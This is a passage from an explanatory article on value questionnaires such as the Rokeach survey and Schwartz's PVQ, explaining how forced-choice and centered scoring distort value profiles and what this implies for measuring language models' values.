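# What criticisms of forced-choice value questionnaires imply for measuring the values of language models

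## Value questionnaires and how they are given to language models

A value inventory is a questionnaire that scores how important values such as security, independence and care for others are to the person who answers it. Psychologists have used such inventories since 1931, when Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published the *Study of Values*. In the 2020s, researchers began giving them to large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The scores that one person or model receives across all the values in an inventory are called a value profile.

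The use of value questionnaires on language models has grown quickly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) covers 106 models and about 31.8 million queries, and converts answers to a survey written for people into scores on ten values. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) count fourteen instruments for eliciting a model's values or cultural orientation, five of which are human questionnaires that researchers simply gave to the models. Some of the demand comes from governments, which want to know whether a model trained abroad brings foreign norms into local decisions. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about what such scores can mean, especially when the questionnaire makes people choose between values.

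### Values, attitudes and traits

Psychologists use the word "values" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it can mean almost anything a person approves of. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Honesty counts as a value because it can matter at work, in sport and at home.

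An attitude is narrower than a value, since it concerns a particular object, action or situation. Values help to explain attitudes. More than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey, a large recurring poll, said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that people who put more weight on conformity and tradition agreed less, while people who put more weight on universalism and hedonism agreed more.

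According to *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024), personality traits describe how a person typically acts, while values describe what the person finds important. For example, a man may be talkative at every party and still think that sociability matters little in life.

In the psychological definition, values have an order of importance, and this order guides action. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether someone goes depends on the relative importance of these values to them. An inventory therefore has to measure relative importance, and designers have tried several ways of doing so.

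### The main inventories

Allport and Vernon's *Study of Values*, later revised with Gardner Lindzey, covers six values: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. Every item sets some of these values against each other. In one part, respondents divide three points between two options, and in the other they rank four options. A short online adaptation, *Values Survey*, keeps the ranking format. One item begins "A good government should aim chiefly at..." and offers four endings: aid for the poor, sick and old (social), the growth of manufacturing and trade (economic), higher ethical principles in policy (religious), and power and respect among nations (political). Respondents cannot rank all four first, however much they like them. Pack wrote in *The Measurement of Values*, a master's thesis from the early 1970s, that most of the empirical work on values up to that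 time came from the *Study of Values*.

The Rokeach Value Survey, developed by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, uses two lists of 18 values each instead of scenarios. One list contains "terminal" values, which are end states a person might want to reach, and the other contains "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving. A typical entry is "Freedom (independence and free choice)". Respondents rank the values in each list from most to least important.

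Schwartz built the first versions of the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) from all of Rokeach's items, adding new ones to fill gaps and replacing ranking with rating (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*). Respondents rate each of 57 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as a guiding principle in their own lives. *Investigating End-Users' Values in Agriculture Mobile Applications Development* (2022) gives the full nine-point scale, which runs from 7 ("of supreme importance") through 0 ("not important") to −1 ("opposed to my values").

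People with little schooling found the abstract nouns of the SVS difficult, so Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes people instead of naming values. One portrait begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and the respondent answers "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The designers simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The standard version has 40 portraits, the European Social Survey uses 21, and a revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57. Smallenbroek and colleagues call the PVQ the most used value instrument today.

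Both of Schwartz's questionnaires rest on one theory, which names ten basic values and arranges them in a circle.

| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
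| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for religious and cultural custom | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
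| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighboring values on the circle express similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, for example, and seeking novelty tends to conflict with respecting custom. If the theory is right, people who rate one value high should tend to rate its neighbors high and its opposites low. To test this, researchers correlate the ratings and plot the values so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. Schwartz reports that the expected pattern appeared in samples from 67 countries. A later refinement divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, for example by separating care for nature from the rest of universalism. The PVQ-RR measures each of the 19 with three portraits.

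### Rating, ranking and what makes a score good

On a rating scale, respondents score each item separately, so they can call everything very important. A forced-choice item requires them to choose between statements or put them in order. By these definitions, the *Study of Values* and the Rokeach survey are forced-choice inventories, while the SVS and the PVQ are rating scales.

Researchers give language models the Schwartz instruments more often than any other value questionnaires. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the 40-item PVQ to compare Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses it alongside questionnaires on charitable giving and everyday behavior, and *STONIC* (2026) uses it as a reference point for tests built from scenarios. Didenko and colleagues also list a 2026 study by Zhang and Han, who had 30 models rate all 57 items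 of the SVS. Because these value profiles are based on ratings, an objection to forced choice does not automatically apply to them. It may still apply indirectly, because many researchers later convert the ratings into relative scores.

Psychologists judge a score partly by its reliability, its consistency across items or repeated measurements. A common index is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when a respondent's answers to the items for one value rise and fall together. Researchers often look for 0.7 or more. Schwartz reports alphas of 0.64 for security and only 0.37 for tradition among Israeli students who took the PVQ. Such figures are low partly because a few portraits have to cover a broad value, but they still mean that a single person's tradition score is rough.

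Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. Researchers can check it by measuring the same value with two methods. The same Israeli students also took the SVS. Their two power scores correlated at 0.60 and their two security scores at 0.67, while power on the PVQ correlated at −0.43 with universalism on the SVS, its opposite on the circle. These correlations are decent evidence of validity, though both questionnaires come from one author and one theory. Questionnaires from different authors and theories can agree much less. Pack gave five sets of value scales to 208 college students in Vancouver and found little overlap between the sets. Scores for what looked like the same value were more closely related to other scores from the same questionnaire than to each other.

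Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts something outside the test, such as behavior. Schwartz cites studies that link value scores to voting, choice of university major, consumer purchases and environmental behavior. Criterion validity is probably the property that matters most to anyone who wants to know how a model will treat its users.

Scores also differ in what they are relative to. In 1944 the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished three kinds of unit, which Clemans (1966) restates in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*. A raw score, which Cattell also called "interactive", depends on no other score. A normative score depends on how other people scored. An ipsative score, from the Latin *ipse*, "self", depends on the same person's scores on other scales. In Clemans's hypothetical example, a graduate student gets a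 raw score of 500 on an entrance examination. On a normative scale where the group's average is 50, the student's score is also 50. In ipsative units, where each student's four scores add up to 100, the same result becomes 29.2, which ties with one of the student's other scores and is higher than the remaining two.

### One questionnaire, one model

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) describes giving the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

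The study began with a prompt (the text that the model receives) close to the instructions for human respondents: for each portrait, answer how much the person described is like you, from 1 to 6. All 57 portraits followed in one block, so the model could see its earlier answers as it wrote the later ones. Half the runs used the male wording of the portraits and half the female.

A model can follow such a request because of instruction tuning. After its main training, a language model only continues text, so it might continue a questionnaire with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with suitable responses, until it responds to what the user wants. Even so, a chatbot asked about itself tends to explain, qualify its answer or mention that it is an AI. Rozen and colleagues added the words "without elaborating on your reasoning", and the models then returned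 only numbers.

The researchers also had to choose a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. At 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so in principle it gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. Higher settings allow less probable words. Rozen and colleagues ran everything at both 0 and 0.7. Replies may vary even at 0, because servers process requests in batches of changing size, which introduces small numerical differences. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts.

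The question "How much like you is this person?" assumes that there is a "you", and it is far from clear who that would be for a model. Many researchers supply one by describing a character, or persona, in the prompt and instructing the model to answer as that character. Rozen and colleagues tried several kinds of persona: a title and surname, demographic details (age, gender, occupation and hobby), a short biography that the model had written itself, and a "value anchor", which tells the model to answer as a person with a given priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". A profile obtained with a persona describes how the model portrays that character, not how it answers by default.

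A program then parses the reply into data by reading off the numbers and matching each one to its portrait. Refusals need a separate rule. Didenko and colleagues warn against treating refusals as a sign of values, since they partly reflect regulation and safety policy. Some researchers, such as Pellert and colleagues, avoid parsing by computing scores from the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer.

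If a model answers 6, 5 and 6 to the three portraits for one value, its score for that value is the average, about 5.7. Rozen and colleagues then subtracted the average of all 57 answers from each value's score, a step called centering, which *AI and My Values* (2026) also uses with human participants. Other teams use the averages without centering them. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) presented the answer scale once from high to low and once from low to high, then averaged the results, because models react to the order of options.

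Studies report a list or chart of 19 scores (ten with the older versions), often beside human figures. Rozen and colleagues ranked each model's values by score and compared the ranking with that of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They also checked whether the scores across many runs formed Schwartz's circle. The runs did not resemble a human population with the plain prompt, but they came close with value anchors, both in the order of the values and in the correlations between them.

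The same model, given the same 57 portraits, can therefore produce a profile that is unlike people's or very similar to them, depending on a sentence in the prompt. Because the profile uses the same value names and scale as a person's, readers may interpret it the same way. Psychologists have spent decades documenting faults in such scores when the respondents are human. Which of those faults also affect the profiles reported for models?

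## How forced-choice scoring fixes the total and distorts the scores

The oldest objection to forced-choice inventories applies equally to people and language models because it is about arithmetic. The usual scoring rule gives every respondent the same total number of points, so a higher score on one scale leaves fewer points for the others. The correlations between scales therefore partly reflect the scoring rule.

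### One block scored by hand

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) use a sample block of four statements, each belonging to a different scale, in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*. (IRT stands for item response theory, a family of statistical models for questionnaire answers.) The respondent marks one statement as "most like me" and one as "least like me". The "most" statement adds 2 points to its scale, the "least" statement adds 0, and each unmarked statement adds 1. Two people who answer differently might score as follows.

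| Statement | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxes easily | 1 | 2 (most) |
| Is careful over detail | 2 (most) | 0 (least) |
| Enjoys working with others | 0 (least) | 1 |
| Sets high personal standards | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Anyone else who completes the block also gets 4 points. After 30 such blocks everyone has 120 points, whether all the statements describe them perfectly or none do.

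The value inventories work the same way. In the Rokeach survey, the ranks from 1 to 18 add up to 171 for every respondent, and in the *Study of Values* every item has a fixed point total. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* describes a newer value inventory with the same property.

In 1970, L. E. Hicks distinguished fully ipsative measures, whose scores add up to the same total for everyone, from partially ipsative ones, whose total varies somewhat. A questionnaire becomes partially ipsative if, for example, some statements earn no points for any scale, because some respondents choose those statements more often than others do. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared forced-choice personality tests with matching rating scales in 49 samples and found that most of the forced-choice tests were partially ipsative. The proofs below hold exactly for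 fully ipsative scores, and partially ipsative scores show the same effects more weakly.

### What follows from a fixed total

Suppose an inventory has k scales, and the scores x₁ to xₖ add up to the same total T for every respondent. The covariance of two scores measures how much they rise and fall together across respondents. A score's covariance with itself is its variance, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The covariance matrix is a table of all the covariances, with one row and one column for each scale.

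Each row of this matrix adds up to zero. For the first scale:

Cov(x₁, x₁) + Cov(x₁, x₂) + … + Cov(x₁, xₖ) = Cov(x₁, T) = 0

The last step holds because T is the same for everyone, so its covariance with any score is zero. The row includes the variance of x₁, which is positive unless all respondents have the same score. The other entries must therefore add up to a negative number, so every scale whose scores vary correlates negatively with at least one other scale, whatever the respondents are like.

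Because every row of the matrix adds up to zero, each column equals the sum of the other columns with the sign reversed. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent columns, is therefore at most k − 1. Likewise, anyone who knows five of the six scores from the *Study of Values* can find the sixth by subtraction. Clemans imagines a researcher who uses that inventory to choose candidates for the ministry and finds that the religious scale is the best single predictor of success. The researcher could drop that scale and predict success exactly as well from the other five as from all six.

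If all the scales have the same variance v, the number of scales also determines their average correlation. The k variances on the diagonal of the matrix add up to kv. The whole matrix adds up to zero, so the remaining k(k − 1) entries add up to −kv, and their average is −v/(k − 1). Dividing by v turns covariances into correlations:

average correlation = −1/(k − 1)

This is −0.5 for three scales, −0.2 for six and about −0.11 for ten.

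Clemans also proved that when k underlying traits all correlate with each other to the same degree, every ipsative correlation equals −1/(k − 1), however strong the original correlation was. Three values that correlate at 0.8 among the respondents therefore produce the same table as three uncorrelated values, with −0.5 for every pair.

Real data look much like this. In the manual of the *Study of Values*, 11 of the 15 correlations between the six scales are negative for a sample of women, and 13 are negative for a sample of men. Clemans estimated 11 for the women and 12 for the men, using only the number of scales and the spread of the correlations. This matters for any theory in which values conflict, such as Schwartz's, because a forced-choice inventory produces many negative correlations even when the values don't conflict.

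The fixed total also limits what the scores can predict. Let y be any measure outside the questionnaire, such as a grade or a count of harmful replies. The covariances of the k scales with y add up to Cov(T, y), which is zero because the total T never changes. If some scales relate positively to y, others must therefore relate negatively.

Clemans calculated how each of six ability tests correlated with the grades of 129 University of Washington students, before and after converting the scores to ipsative form. He could make this comparison because the tests had ordinary raw scores.

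| Test | Correlation with grades, raw | Correlation with grades, ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Mechanical knowledge | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Spelling | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Social studies | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.31 | −0.02 |

Ipsative scoring makes mathematics look unrelated to grades, although the raw mathematics scores correlate positively with them. It also makes mechanical knowledge, which is unrelated to grades in the raw scores, look like a handicap. The best weighted combination of the six raw scores correlated with grades at 0.591, while the best combination of the ipsative scores reached only 0.470, less than vocabulary or social studies alone.

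Ipsative scores predict less accurately because the conversion removes each student's overall level, which in this group was associated with good grades. Clemans proved that the combined prediction is always less accurate unless the weights of the raw scores in the best prediction add up to zero, so that raising every score by the same amount would not change the prediction. Value scores need not meet this condition. Suppose researchers correlate forced-choice value scores from many language models with how often each model complies with dangerous requests, and find that some values "protect" against compliance and others "encourage" it. The fixed total may have produced part of that contrast.

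### Two students in Clemans's example

Clemans gives a smaller, invented example that makes it easier to see how the scores change. It has ten first-year graduate students and four attributes: an entrance examination (I), undergraduate grades (II), a general adjustment questionnaire (III) and educational progress (IV). Person 10 is the student from the earlier illustration of raw, normative and ipsative units, who scored 500 on the entrance examination. Person 2 did better than Person 10 on the first three attributes. All ten students have 50 on attribute IV because they have reached the same stage of their education.

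| | I | II | III | IV | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2, standard scores | 58 | 67 | 63 | 50 | 238 |
| Person 10, standard scores | 50 | 39 | 44 | 50 | 183 |
| Person 2, ipsative scores | 23.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Person 10, ipsative scores | 29.2 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 29.2 | 100 (rounded) |

Clemans adds the same number to each of a student's four scores so that they add up to 100. This number is (100 − 238)/4 = −34.5 for person 2 and (100 − 183)/4 = −20.75 for person 10. Person 2, who has the higher total, therefore loses more on every attribute. On attribute I, person 2 leads 58 to 50 in standard scores but trails 23.5 to 29.2 in ipsative scores. The differences between a student's own scores stay the same. Person 2 scores 9 points higher on attribute II than on attribute I both before and after the conversion.

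All ten students had the same standard score on Attribute IV, yet their ipsative scores on it range from 14.5 to 35.0, and they now differ more on it than on any other attribute. The 35.0 belongs to person 9, who came last or joint last on the other three. A value that everyone holds equally strongly could therefore look like the one on which people differ most. Clemans points out that nobody could detect this in the *Study of Values*, because it produces only ipsative scores and the raw scores are unknown.

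The scores also depend on which other attributes the test includes. When Clemans left out attribute IV and recalculated the same students' scores, the new ipsative scores for attributes I, II and III correlated with the old ones at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.34. By the same reasoning, a "security" score from a six-value inventory can't be compared with one from a ten-value inventory, even if both use the same statements about security.

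### Reliability and factor analysis

Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of reliability, assumes that a higher score on an item reflects a higher level of the trait, and that random error in one item is independent of error in the others. Forced-choice scoring violates both assumptions, as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain. Someone who cares about careful work may mark a statement about it "most" in one block and "least" in the next, because the second block contains three things they care about more. The answers fit the person's priorities, but the scale receives 2 points and then 0, which looks inconsistent. The errors aren't independent either, because a slip that gives one statement an extra point takes a point from another in the same block.

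Psychologists disagree about whether forced-choice scoring makes reliability estimates too high or too low. Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn suggested in *Spuriouser and Spuriouser* (1988) that reported reliabilities are too high. Baron argued in *Strengths and Limitations of Ipsative Measurement* (1996) that alpha, a common estimate of reliability, comes out too low in questionnaires with many scales.

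Both could be right about different questionnaires. With many scales, a statement is compared with different statements in each block, so its points vary even when the respondent is consistent. With only two scales, such as tradition and hedonism, every block compares the same two values. A respondent who slightly prefers tradition may choose it every time, which makes the tradition scale look highly reliable. But the answers show only a steady preference between the two values, and the respondent could care a lot or very little about both. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares think the size and direction of the error depend on the conditions, and that the true precision of such questionnaires is unknown.

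The fixed total also causes problems for factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a few latent traits. The common maximum-likelihood version fails because one column of the covariance matrix is redundant. Principal components analysis, a related method, still produces results, but they can be misleading. Dunlap and Cornwell (1994), in *Factor-Analysis of Ipsative Measures*, showed that the fixed total alone creates k − 1 artificial factors that set some scales against others and obscure any real relations. They advised against using factor analysis on such data at all. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, agrees that the ordinary methods are misleading but describes corrected ones for some kinds of ipsative data.

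An example in *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022) shows how much results can change when scores are treated as ipsative. Six raters score five stimuli. Rater 5 gives every stimulus between 18 and 20, and rater 6 gives every stimulus between 3 and 5. When Abdi treats the scores as comparable across raters, the main dimension accounts for 83% of the variance and has raters 5 and 6 at opposite ends. When he treats them as ipsative and adjusts each rater's scores to that rater's own average and spread, the main dimension separates two raters who prefer stimuli A and D from four who prefer B, C and E. Raters 5 and 6 are now on the same side because they have similar preferences. Neither analysis is wrong, but a researcher who saw only the second wouldn't know that rater 5 likes everything far more than rater 6 does.

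### The dispute over comparing people

Allport and Vernon already warned in their 1931 manual, which Clemans quotes, that the scores show only the relative importance of the six values. An apathetic person's highest value, they wrote, could be weaker than the lowest value of someone who feels strongly about all six.

The later dispute was about using such scores to compare people, above all job applicants. Hicks gave the example of scientists who average low on the aesthetic scale. They may care about beauty as much as other people do, but score so high on the theoretical scale that few points remain for anything else. Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn argued that comparing individuals on ipsative scores is meaningless, and that the fixed total produces spurious correlations with job performance or any other outside measure. They and Closs, who repeated the criticism in 1996, concluded that employers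 should not use ipsative scores to select staff, according to Hontangas, Leenen and colleagues (2016), in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*.

Saville and Willson (1991) defended ipsative scales as a valid alternative to normative ones and claimed that researchers could soundly factor-analyze them. Cornwell and Dunlap (1994) replied in *On the Questionable Soundness of Factoring Ipsative Data* that even when an ipsative scale correlated highly with its normative counterpart, factor analysis of the ipsative scores gave predictable patterns unrelated to those in the normative scores. They concluded that ipsative scores contain only categorical information across individuals.

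Both sides were partly right. Making scores ipsative subtracts a person's average from each of their scores. This shift may be small enough that each ipsative score still tracks its normative counterpart well. But because all of a person's scores shift by the same amount, the correlations between scales can change considerably. Saville and Willson's evidence on single scales therefore does not justify factor analysis, though some single scores may still be useful where factor analysis fails.

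Some evidence also suggests that the forced-choice format has benefits, despite what its scoring loses. Clemans reports that Talbott compared the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a forced-choice personality test, with rating scales that Wright had written for the same traits. The forced-choice test predicted eight of ten outcomes better. Clemans did not think this contradicted the mathematics, which compares ipsative scores with perfect non-ipsative counterparts that may be impossible to write. Chawota and colleagues, however, found that more ipsative tests had weaker construct validity, although faking raised their scores less.

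Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring rule, which treats a preference among statements as if it were a set of separate ratings. They propose replacing it with a statistical model called Thurstonian IRT.

### Whether more scales solve the problem

Baron's 1996 article contains the most careful defense of the traditional scores. Baron concedes that they distort the profile of anyone who is high or low on everything, but argues that very few people will be like that if a questionnaire has about 30 nearly independent scales. The scores will then rank most people on each scale in almost the right order. The Occupational Personality Questionnaire, a widely used test for selecting staff, has about that many scales (30 or 32, depending on the version).

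*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) explains the distortion using the example of a person who is extremely high on one trait and almost as high on another. If the questionnaire measures only those two traits, the person always chooses the first and gets the lowest possible score on the second. With 30 traits, the two are rarely compared, so the person chooses the second in most of its comparisons and gets a high score on it.

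Clemans had already derived a formula that makes it possible to check the defense. Suppose all k scales correlate with each other at a, and someone makes them ipsative by subtracting each person's average. The correlation r between an original score and its ipsative version is then

r = √[(k − 1)(1 − a)/k]

The following table applies it to inventories of different sizes.

| Number of scales | Average correlation after scoring | r if a = 0 | r if a = 0.3 | r if a = 0.5 |
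|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 30 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The defense looks good for 30 independent scales but weaker when the scales correlate. Bartram's *The Relationship between Ipsatized and Normative Measures of Personality* (1996) found nearly the same values by simulation, with a correlation between ipsatized and normative scores (r) of 0.98 for 30 independent scales and 0.82 when the scales correlated at 0.3. Correlation between scales lowers r much more than having few scales does, and six independent scales give a higher r than 30 that correlate at 0.3. As the number of scales grows, r approaches but never exceeds √(1 − a), where a is the correlation between scales, so with a = 0.3 even a thousand scales would not raise r above 0.84.

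The table's correlations are high even for short inventories, at 0.91 for six scales and 0.95 for ten, but they assume that the scales are independent. Values are unlikely to be independent if some people feel strongly about all of them and others about none, a contrast Allport and Vernon drew in their own warning. Even with independent scales, the scoring shifts scores more in short inventories. It removes each person's average, which has a standard deviation of 1/√k for k scales, measured in units of one scale's standard deviation. That is about 0.18 for 30 scales, 0.32 for ten and 0.41 for six. Roughly a third of the respondents to a six-value inventory would therefore have all six scores shifted by more than 0.41 standard deviations.

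The formula also assumes that the original scores contain no error, but real forced choices are noisy and record only an order. Hontangas and colleagues simulated questionnaires with four traits and report that the traditional scores correlated with the true levels at 0.72 when the traits were independent and at 0.52 when they correlated at 0.5. For the same two cases, the formula gives 0.87 and 0.61. The simulated figures may come from an earlier study by the same team, which assumed a different way of answering, because they average to that study's overall result.

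Schulte and colleagues tested the defense with simulated questionnaires that measured from 5 to 30 traits, in blocks of three statements. When every statement described the high end of its trait, the traditional scores added up to the same total for every simulated respondent, even with 30 traits, so no one could have used them to tell which respondents were high or low overall.

The scores were also imprecise. With 30 traits, 1,000 respondents and statements about as good as those in a well-known personality questionnaire, the typical error was 0.67 standard deviations. At that level of error, a 95% interval for an average person extends 1.31 standard deviations in each direction and covers most of the population. Earlier simulations gave more favorable results, probably because they assumed unusually good statements.

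Designers of value inventories cannot easily avoid the distortion by adding scales, because the theory behind an inventory determines how many values it measures. They could divide Schwartz's ten values into 30 narrower ones, but those split from the same value would correlate with each other, and Baron's argument requires nearly independent scales.

### Comparisons within one respondent

Ipsative scores do support comparisons between one respondent's own scales. In Clemans's example, person 10 scores equally high on attributes I and IV, lower on III and lowest on II, whether the scores are standard or ipsative. These orders can also be validly compared between people. For instance, attribute II comes first for person 2 and last for person 10. But Abdi warns that two people may rank three occupations in the same order even though one would enjoy all three and the other dreads them.

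The same limits apply to language models. If one model's forced-choice profile has security above self-direction and another's has the reverse, researchers can report that difference in priorities, but they can't conclude that the first model cares more about security than the second. If a model's benevolence score falls after further training, they also can't conclude that the training made it less benevolent, because the score would fall too if another value had become more important to the model.

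For some purposes an order of priorities is enough. Abdi describes a consensus against using ipsative data in psychological assessment, except in personal counseling, where clients want to know which of their own interests or values come first. This exception may also explain why clinicians and methodologists disagree. De Vries's *The agreement between ipsative and normative questionnaires using compositional data analysis techniques* reports that methodologists have criticized these questionnaires heavily, while clinicians have kept using them and been satisfied. Ranking suits values better than abilities because, in Schwartz's account, the relative importance of values guides action.

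Even comparing one respondent's scores with each other requires care, because it assumes that the underlying scales have equal averages and equal spreads. If the statements for one value are more attractive than the others, that value will tend to come first for everyone. Clemans showed that researchers can detect and correct unequal averages by expressing each score as a deviation from the group's average for that scale.

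Unequal spreads are worse. Clemans took three attributes, doubled the spread of the second, halved the spread of the third and made the scores ipsative again. The new scores for the three attributes correlated with the earlier ones at 0.93, 0.47 and −0.57, so scores on the third tended to rank the students in the opposite order. He proved that standardizing the scores afterwards does not fix this. Test makers have to equalize the spreads of the underlying scales beforehand, but they cannot observe those scales with a forced-choice inventory.

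## Ratings, rankings and the practice of centering

Most value profiles of language models come from rating scales, which don't impose the fixed total that distorts forced-choice scores. Centering the ratings, which means subtracting each respondent's average from them, introduces that fixed total. Schwartz advises users of his questionnaires to center because of a problem with ratings that had long led other psychologists to prefer ranking.

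### The case for each format

Rokeach used ranking because he saw values as priorities. Someone who cares about both honesty and success shows which matters more only when the two conflict, and a ranking task creates that conflict. In 1989 he and Sandra Ball-Rokeach defended ranking on these grounds and objected that people who rate values call them all important. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report from the early 1980s, the psychologist Feather had worried that an easier task would make people less willing to decide what matters most.

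Supporters of rating reply that some values may really be tied. If someone finds two values equally important, a forced choice may put them in order on artificial grounds, as Podolskiy notes in *Measurement of individual values*. Ranking is also hard work, and by one estimate it takes three times as long as rating. In *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) presented evidence that ratings are the more valid measure.

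In earlier studies of Rokeach's values, ratings and rankings produced much the same order on average. The results for individuals matched less closely, mainly because people could give several values the same rating. Rankings were slightly more stable when people answered a second time, while ratings predicted other measures somewhat better.

### An experiment with child-rearing values

The 1980 General Social Survey, a large recurring survey of American adults, included an experiment that compared ratings with rankings. Alwin and Krosnick (1985) analyzed the results in *The measurement of values in surveys*, and *The Measurement of Values for Children* gives the details for 973 parents.

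The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three forms, each listing 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Two forms used a shortened ranking task by the sociologist Melvin Kohn and differed only in whether they called the child "he" or "a child". On these two forms, respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and the single most desirable of those, then the three least important and the single least important of those. On the third form, respondents rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

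In the ranking forms, the top quality earned 5 points, the next two 4 each, the seven the respondent didn't mention 3 each, the next two 2 each and the last one 1, so everyone's points added up to 39. The rating form did not fix the total, and the average parent rated more than four of the 13 qualities extremely important. For example, 25% of raters gave being neat and clean this rating, although only 6% of rankers put it among their top three.

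Despite this, the two formats produced almost the same average order, with a correlation of 0.966 between them. In both, honesty came first and the last value was acting as a boy or girl should. A researcher who only wanted to know what a population values most could have used either format.

The qualities were related very differently in the rankings and the ratings. In the ranking data, a single latent factor had obedience, good manners and cleanliness at one end and good judgment, responsibility and curiosity at the other, so parents who put more weight on conformity seemed to put less on self-direction. In the rating data, all 13 qualities correlated positively. Conformity and self-direction formed two separate factors with a correlation of 0.678, so parents who valued one tended to value the other.

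The ranking format guaranteed part of this contrast, because the ranks have a fixed total and placing one quality higher forces others lower. The analysis used a factor model built for ipsative data, which accounts for this constraint but cannot remove it. However, the constraint does not determine which qualities group together, and the groupings were similar in both formats. The opposition between conformity and self-direction is therefore probably not just an artifact of the format, though its strength is hard to judge.

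The analysis then tested how well parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted their position between self-direction and conformity. For the raters, this position was the difference between the two factors, which removed the general tendency to rate everything high or low. The predictors explained 44% of the variance among rankers and 27% among raters. This result favors ranking, but the one-factor model behind the 44% fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.66 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

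Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, suspected that some raters had avoided difficult choices by calling every quality highly and equally desirable. When they removed respondents who barely distinguished between the qualities, the rating results resembled those usually found with rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method.

Whether this follows depends on why those people gave such similar ratings. A ranking task would make them reveal real priorities if they were avoiding effort, but invent priorities if the qualities were equally important to them. Removing these respondents from the sample doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removes both kinds of people.

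### Schwartz's compromise

Schwartz has people rate their values, then works out their priorities from the ratings. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), he writes that ranking gives only the relative importance of each value, while rating gives its absolute importance and also lets researchers derive priorities. He thinks they should usually do so, because attitudes and behavior depend on tradeoffs between values. The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) also includes a little ranking, since respondents first choose their most and least important values and use them as reference points for rating the others.

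In his proposal for the European Social Survey (2023), Schwartz writes that people use rating scales differently. Some rate most values as highly important, some stay near the middle, and others give only a few high ratings. Two people with the same priorities but different rating habits will have different raw scores on every value.

He gives two ways to correct for this. Researchers can treat each person's average rating as a covariate, to statistically remove whatever the average predicts, or they can center the scores. The University of Texas at Austin's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers the same two options for questionnaires with 10 and 20 items.

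The advice to center scores applies only to some analyses. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, recommends centered scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating values with other variables. It recommends raw scores for reliability, factor analysis, maps of the value circle and regressions that use several values as predictors. The scoring manual for the 57-item questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), also specifies which analyses should use centering.

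### How centering restores the fixed total

Subtracting a person's average from each of their ratings makes the results add up to zero. Whether the value scores also add up to zero depends on how many items measure each value.

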